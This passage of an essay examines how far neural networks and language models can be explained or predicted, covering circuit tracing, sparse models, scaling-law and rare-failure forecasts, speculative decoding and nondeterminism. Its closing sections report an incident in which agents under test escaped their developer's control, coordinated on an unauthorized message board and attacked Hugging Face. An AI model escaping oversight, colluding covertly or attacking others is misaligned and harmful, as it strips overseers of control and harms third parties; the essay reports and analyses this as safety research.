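Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose a simplified account of a network makes 100 independent errors, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Their sum will usually be within 20 of zero, but a proof that doesn't use any information about how they combine must allow for a sum as large as 100. When they simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no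 short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest accepting arguments about typical errors instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

### Were the tasks too tidy?

A sceptic could object that researchers chose these tasks because they have neat solutions. Modular addition is already a kind of rotation, so a network unsurprisingly solves it with circles. Finding the largest of four numbers is also a tidy problem. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies how networks learn related mathematical operations, calls the method for modular addition elegant but specific to that task. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort on one small task with a single mechanism, and that larger models use many more mechanisms on much harder problems.

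The objection is right that the results are limited: they show that training sometimes produces an explicable mechanism, but they are little evidence of how often it does. Tasks such as recognizing a pedestrian or continuing a story may have no simple solution for training to find. Even when a task does have one, the network may not learn it. The modular addition network memorized its training examples at first, and could have continued to do so.

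Wolfram's tasks are also biased, but in the opposite direction, towards solutions with no neat explanation. Many arrays produce a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps, and there is no reason to expect the arrays that meet this requirement to have anything in common, because it doesn't favour one kind of pattern over another. Researchers would get better evidence by choosing tasks without knowing whether they have a neat solution, and reporting how many they could explain.

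### Tracing a language model's steps

For large language models, the closest comparable figure comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, and reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The estimate is informal, and the cases described in detail are the successes.

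A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate part of the first. It replaces the neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name each feature after the kind of text that activates it. For one prompt, an attribution graph then shows which features influenced one another and, finally, the output. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains the method and tests it on a smaller, 18-layer model.

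For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model correctly answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". To check this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of the mechanism.

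This result bears on Greif's worry that the elements of a computer model have no meaning of their own. Nobody assigned a variable to Texas, but training produced a group of features that respond to Texas and affect the output as a representation of Texas should.

Another experiment concerns rhyme. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Someone watching these features could therefore have made a good guess at the last word of the line without running the later passes that generate the line. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

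The graphs leave out a lot. The readable model doesn't match the original exactly, so each graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for the difference. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Even in the successful cases, Lindsey and colleagues say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They think a faithful description would need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

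### Building networks that are easier to read

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so there are fewer paths to trace.

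The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for a small circuit that could do it while the rest of the model was fixed at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. The search is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, which is consistent with the theorems on how hard the smallest circuit is to find. The researchers removed some superfluous parts by hand.

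The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. At the end of the string, an attention step locates the opening mark and copies its type. Deleting the circuit severely damages the full model's performance on the task.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. A simple list with one bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list with two brackets in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the circuit should treat it as a simple list. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that long lists would cause such errors, and the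 prediction held on lists they had not used to find the explanation. The same lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

They interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they picked because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later and less selective paper, reports finding meanings for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models. It does not find the same in ordinary dense models, which include nearly all the models people use.

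At a given size, the sparser models of Gao and colleagues are easier to interpret but worse at predicting code, which fits Wolfram's view that there is a trade-off between power and understanding. However, making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both interpretability and performance. So at these sizes, a model can be made easier to understand without becoming weaker, if its developers are willing to use more computation. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones, but have early results from using them to interpret ordinary models.

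### A small part that carries a lot

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal patterns that a model can put into words. Their tool was the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the lens and reproduces a small example on an open model.

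The patterns occur in the model's middle layers and form what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. They compare it to a global workspace, which in neuroscience is a system that makes a small part of the brain's activity available for many purposes. According to Anthropic's summary, once the pattern for France is active in Claude, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold a normal conversation, but it lost more demanding abilities such as multi-step reasoning.

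The company Apolo says the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variation in the model's internal activity. This suggests that a small part of a network can explain much of how it handles some tasks, much as a coarse-grained automaton keeps a few features and drops the rest. But Anthropic says the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, so those abilities need a separate explanation.

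The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with one of the researchers before publication, and Anthropic did further analysis in response to their questions. Outside scrutiny like this is useful because few people can examine the internals of a commercial model.

### Is it worth explaining networks from the bottom up?

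In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability is the wrong approach to large models. They consider these models complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the important properties appear only at a larger scale. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to detect or change traits such as honesty.

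They also argue that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fill a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation were possible, they say, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. The modular addition network is consistent with this argument. It has roughly 225,000 weights, but its mechanism takes only a few paragraphs to explain, and a pocket calculator does the same job with far fewer parts. Like the limit from algorithmic complexity, however, the argument applies only to explanations of everything a model does. An explanation of a single behavior can be short, such as the few lines that describe how Claude got from Dallas to Austin.

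Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest point is that the exceptions a short explanation leaves out are often the cases in which a system is dangerous. The bracket circuit is a partial answer, because the explanation of how it works revealed an exception. But the circuit performs one simple task in a small model, and an explanation can only reveal failures of the mechanism it describes.

They add that the field has a poor record. For example, some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a network gave almost the same pictures after researchers randomized layers of the network. Researchers studying the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months to find neurons involved in one task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a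 model's activity into readable features, after they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

This is fair criticism of particular methods, but the conclusion that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" was too strong even then, because the experiments with Texas and California had already appeared and had changed the model's answers as the explanation predicted. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published an essay in favour of more interpretability research. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. They reply that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active, not what each neuron is doing, so the comparison supports their approach rather than his.

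The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Lindsey and colleagues group features under headings such as "Texas" and leave out most of the detail, so they are not explaining the model neuron by neuron either. They defend working upwards from the internals because it can reveal mechanisms that nobody would have thought to look for, but they agree that simpler methods may be enough to test a hypothesis once there is one. The J-space is also a pattern across many neurons, of the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott want people to study.

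A partial explanation can be enough to show why a model answered "Austin", or to change the answer to "Sacramento", but not to establish that the model has no hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

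## Measuring how well a model's behaviour can be foreseen

Turing thought the teacher of a learning machine might predict its behaviour to some extent without knowing what went on inside it. Developers now make predictions of this kind about language models, and researchers have measured how often the predictions come true. They range from averages over huge amounts of text to a single answer or even a single word.

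### Training loss

Before a company pays for a large training run, it wants to know how good the resulting model will be. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text. Researchers train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to larger sizes. A common form of the curve is

loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ,

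where p is the number of weights, d is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the small models. E is called the irreducible loss because no increase in size or data removes it. This has nothing to do with computational irreducibility.

Suppose each model is ten times larger than the last, with training data to match, and the first three have losses of 3, 2 and 1.5. The improvement halves each time, so we would expect a loss of 1.25 next and a limit of 1. But if the third loss had come out as 1.55 by bad luck, the same reasoning would give 1.35 next and a limit of 1.18. An error of 0.05 in one measurement would thus shift the next prediction by about 0.1 and the predicted limit by about 0.18.

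*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixed record of such forecasts. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that developers should increase a model's size much faster than its data, which led developers to train several early models on too little text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Other researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method that matter most for small models.

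Lourie and colleagues fitted the curve to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. Success depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no regular curve. With 64 combinations they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. At 4 million weights, about 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million.

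The forecast extended to a model about eight times larger than any used to fit the curve. Separate estimates agreed near the data but diverged further out, mostly because they gave different values for the irreducible loss. This affected a comparison of two transformer designs, because the design that did worse in the experiments eventually overtakes the other if each has its own irreducible loss, but never does if both have the same one.

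Within its range, a loss forecast saves a lot of computation. Training one model with a billion weights takes about as much compute as training 65,000 models with 4 million weights each. Like coarse-graining, the forecast keeps one large-scale quantity and drops everything else, including the weights and every individual reply. Unlike an exact projection of an automaton, the loss curve has not been proved, so it may stop working at a larger scale.

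### Scores on tasks

Most users care less about loss than about whether a model can answer questions or write code. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was one of several early attempts to forecast task performance from a model's size, data or computation. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, write that these relationships often proved noisy, and that many researchers now try to predict task scores from the loss instead.

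When researchers re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, as the loss improved, scores either got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

A sudden jump can come from the way a task is scored. Suppose an answer counts only if ten tokens in a row are right, and each is right independently with the same probability:

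| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Judging a model only by its complete answers would show almost no ability and then a rapid rise, even though the model had improved steadily. Choosing a different measure can remove some jumps, but others remain.

Small changes to an experiment can also change the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, the scores of one group's models rose and fell as the loss improved, while those of another group's models followed a smooth curve. The two groups' experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Changing the text used to measure the loss can even reverse which of two training datasets seems better for a task.

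The 39% figure applies to one study's tasks and one kind of curve, so the other 61% may still be predictable by other methods. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that forecasts are unreliable "under current practice" and may improve. One task seemed to have no trend in one set of models, but a trend appeared in another set that covered a wider range of losses.

The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on a steadier relationship that other researchers found. Models trained on the same data with equal loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or design. This helps developers compare designs, but it doesn't tell them what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has reached yet.

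### Success on a single question

An average score is little help in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. If a model gets 80% of a mathematics test right and we know nothing else about the questions, our best estimate of its chance of success is 80% for both the easiest question and the hardest.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) supplies that extra information by rating the questions. It introduces 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative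 reasoning.

The researchers gave the same questions to 15 language models. For each one, they trained a simple program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program used the question's ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this program with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a language model with 8 billion weights that they had trained for this purpose, and the other used standard numerical representations of words.

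The table gives the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen question the model gets right above a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
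| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Representations of words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated. On average, they differed from actual success rates by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four points on new benchmarks.

Some models were easier to predict than others. The score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while the score for o1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think such declines occurred mainly because their questions covered too few combinations of demands and included too few that were hard for the best models. That is plausible, but the results do not rule out that long reasoning is itself harder to predict. All 15 models are now old, and newer ones would get even more of these questions right.

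The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, gives an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This may be the ranking score, which the preprint gives as 0.88 and 0.87 for these models. If it is instead the share of correct predictions, it should be compared with the 71% that always predicting success would achieve for GPT-4o, which answered 71% of the questions correctly.

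When a question has one known answer, predicting that a model will get it right amounts to predicting what it will say. But this prediction can easily take more computation than answering the question, because a language model has to read each new question and rate it on 18 scales. The ratings save work when people reuse them for many models, or when they need to know beforehand whether to trust an answer.

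### Rare outputs

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a developer tries 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful replies, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, since about one such test in 20 would find nothing at that rate. A billion prompts would then produce about 300,000 harmful replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes the same difficulty with OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour is on prompts like those of real users but loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. Developers can also find ways a model can fail by deliberately searching for the worst prompts, but this doesn't measure how often it will fail.

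Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each prompt. They estimate the *probability* that a prompt will produce a certain harmful output, even if the model refuses nearly every time. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Here is an invented example in which the exponent halves whenever there are ten times as many prompts:

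| Number of prompts | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably see nothing wrong, even though the measured probabilities already give reason for concern. The method takes logarithms twice, fits a straight line to the ten riskiest test prompts, and extends the line to make forecasts. The forecasts can therefore depend heavily on which prompts are in the test.

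Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. This margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but a developer may still be able to tell whether a failure is likely to happen in the first week or not for years.

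Risk can also come from many prompts that are each nearly harmless. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%.

These experiments drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but real users may write quite different prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. The paper also proves that the forecast can be badly wrong if the test lacks a rare kind of input that users will supply. For instance, if a model's safeguards fail only in one language and all the test prompts are in another, the failure cannot be forecast from the highest risks in the test.

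The same paper describes a way to train models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In two small test settings, the training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 without harming the models' main abilities. How predictable a model is therefore depends partly on what its developers train it to do.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a single prompt leads to a harmful reply while avoiding most of the sampling. Researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample replies from that version, and correct for the change. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million in the original model and one in ten in the unsafe one. Among 100 replies from the unsafe version, about ten will be that reply. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a reply, because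 the original model is 100,000 times less likely to produce it. The estimate is 10 × 1/100,000 ÷ 100, or one in a million, which matches the reply's probability in the original model. A sample of 100 replies from the original model would almost certainly not include it.

### The next token

Speculative decoding, which runs constantly on the servers that host large models, is the most direct test of whether a large model's output can be predicted with less work. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them. The large model normally needs one pass to generate each token, but it can check four proposed tokens in a single pass.

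When a server has few users, a pass that checks several tokens takes little longer than an ordinary one. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) explains that the processor then spends most of its time fetching the weights from memory, and that it has to fetch them only once to check all the tokens.

The check preserves the large model's probabilities. Suppose the next word can only be "sunny" or "cold". The small model gives "sunny" 70% and "cold" 30%, while the large one gives 90% and 10%. If the small model proposes "sunny", the large model always accepts, because it gives that word a higher probability. If the small model proposes "cold", the large model accepts one time in three and otherwise substitutes "sunny". "Cold" therefore appears in 30% × 1/3 = 10% of cases, as often as if the large model had worked alone. The large model accepts 70% + 10% = 80% of the proposals.

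Now suppose it accepts each guess with a probability of 80%, and the small model guesses four tokens at a time. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects. It also supplies one token of its own, which either replaces the rejected guess or follows the fourth accepted one. On average, each round produces

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.36 tokens.

A reply of 500 tokens then takes about 149 passes of the large model instead of 500. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, a round takes as long as 1.2 passes, so the reply arrives about 2.8 times as fast.

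These rates are only illustrative, because actual rates vary a lot. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the two models, the software, the task, the number of simultaneous users and the length of the text among the things that affect the speed-up. *Speculative Decoding* (2026), which studied the method in a widely used serving program, found that acceptance varies between requests and between positions in the guessed sequence, and that the large model's checking still took most of the running time. A better guessing model doesn't always increase the speed-up, since *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026) reports that deeper guessing models have more guesses accepted but run more slowly. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) found that, for most of the methods tested, runs of accepted guesses were shorter in text whose next token was more uncertain.

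Engineers developed speculative decoding to save time, but it also bears on irreducibility. A much smaller model guesses tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Each accepted token was predicted with much less work than the large model uses. If predicting a token always took all the large model's computation, the method would hardly ever help. Much of a large model's output therefore seems to be predictable, one token at a time, with a fraction of the work.

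However, this doesn't give us a shortcut to the whole reply. The large model still has to run to identify which of the small model's guesses are wrong. Its total number of operations doesn't fall, and usually rises, because it also processes guesses that it then rejects. The method reduces the time taken and the number of sequential passes, but only by a constant factor.

Without the checks, errors would accumulate, because after its first wrong guess the small model would be continuing a different text. If each guessed token has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that ten in a row all pass is about 11%, and for 500 it is about 1 in 10⁴⁸. Even at 99% per token, 500 in a row would all pass less than 1% of the time.

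This makes the small model look worse than it is, because many differences are harmless. A reply that says "large" instead of "big" may mean the same thing. If the large model picks its tokens at random, two of its own replies to the same prompt would also soon differ. But an average acceptance rate can also hide the differences that matter most. A small model might correctly guess every word of a long medical answer except "not".

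### One prompt, eighty replies

A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even when its temperature, which controls the randomness, is set to zero so that it always chooses the most probable token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines asked a model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

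All the replies began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed on the physicist's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The differences began with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

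Thinking Machines found that replies to the same prompt can vary because of batch size, not because of the order in which parallel processors finish their work, as many engineers had thought. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch and divides up the sums differently depending on the batch's size, which can slightly change the results. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny change can decide which one ranks first, and the model then continues from different text.

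Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The rewritten operations made the server slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had put little effort into speeding up its version.

The user's uncertainty therefore had an ordinary cause that engineers could remove. It didn't come from irreducibility, which can affect even a fully deterministic process like rule 30. Turing said that small errors do not grow in a digital computer, and in a sense he was still right, because the server always gave the same result for the same batch of requests. Users couldn't predict that result because they didn't know who else was using the server. After the fix, they can know in advance that a second run will match the first, but this doesn't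 tell them what the first reply will be.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorized. The attack surprised at least one person who later investigated it, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* indicates. OpenAI presumably didn't foresee it either, or it would have stopped the test.

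Afterwards, people could work out a good deal about what had happened. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account of what the agents did and how they worked together. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company still had not disclosed everything.

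The reconstruction is only partial. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models again in similar situations. Investigators would also want to search the training data for similar incidents, and perhaps remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. These are mostly requests for access, which a company could grant. Schliesser's worry that language models have no flight recorder is only partly justified, because investigators had some records, but not enough to settle why the agents acted as they did.

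### Surprise and irreducibility

Even if the behaviour of advanced models is irreducible, people can still run the process in a safe place first. If a rehearsal in a sealed copy of the environment would have revealed the attack, then irreducibility does not explain why the attack came as a surprise, and the incident is not evidence that the models' behaviour is irreducible.

A rehearsal might fail to reveal what an agent will do for reasons simpler than computational irreducibility. An agent's behaviour depends on its environment, which may include websites, other agents and people. For example, a program that always opens the first link on a page follows a simple rule, but nobody can predict where it will be in an hour without knowing what is on the pages. The uncertainty comes from the web, much as the random colours under rule 240 come from its first row.

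Developers also test only a small part of what their systems will encounter. The forecasts for toxic prompts were too low for all eleven models because of how the risks were distributed and which test inputs were chosen. Even a simple program can behave unexpectedly on a kind of input that nobody tested. A payroll program might crash on 29 February because nobody tested that date, but the crash would not show that the program is computationally irreducible.

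A model's behaviour can also surprise people because they haven't investigated it enough. For years, users saw models give different replies to the same prompt at temperature zero, and many accepted a wrong explanation. The behaviour looked random until somebody investigated how requests were batched.

A failed prediction would be better evidence of irreducibility if the people making it had the weights, all the inputs and any random numbers, and had searched hard for a method that needs less computation than running the model. Even then, they might have missed one. Nobody seems to have attempted such a prediction before the Hugging Face incident, so the surprise is evidence of practical unpredictability under the conditions of that test. It provides almost no evidence about whether such a method exists.
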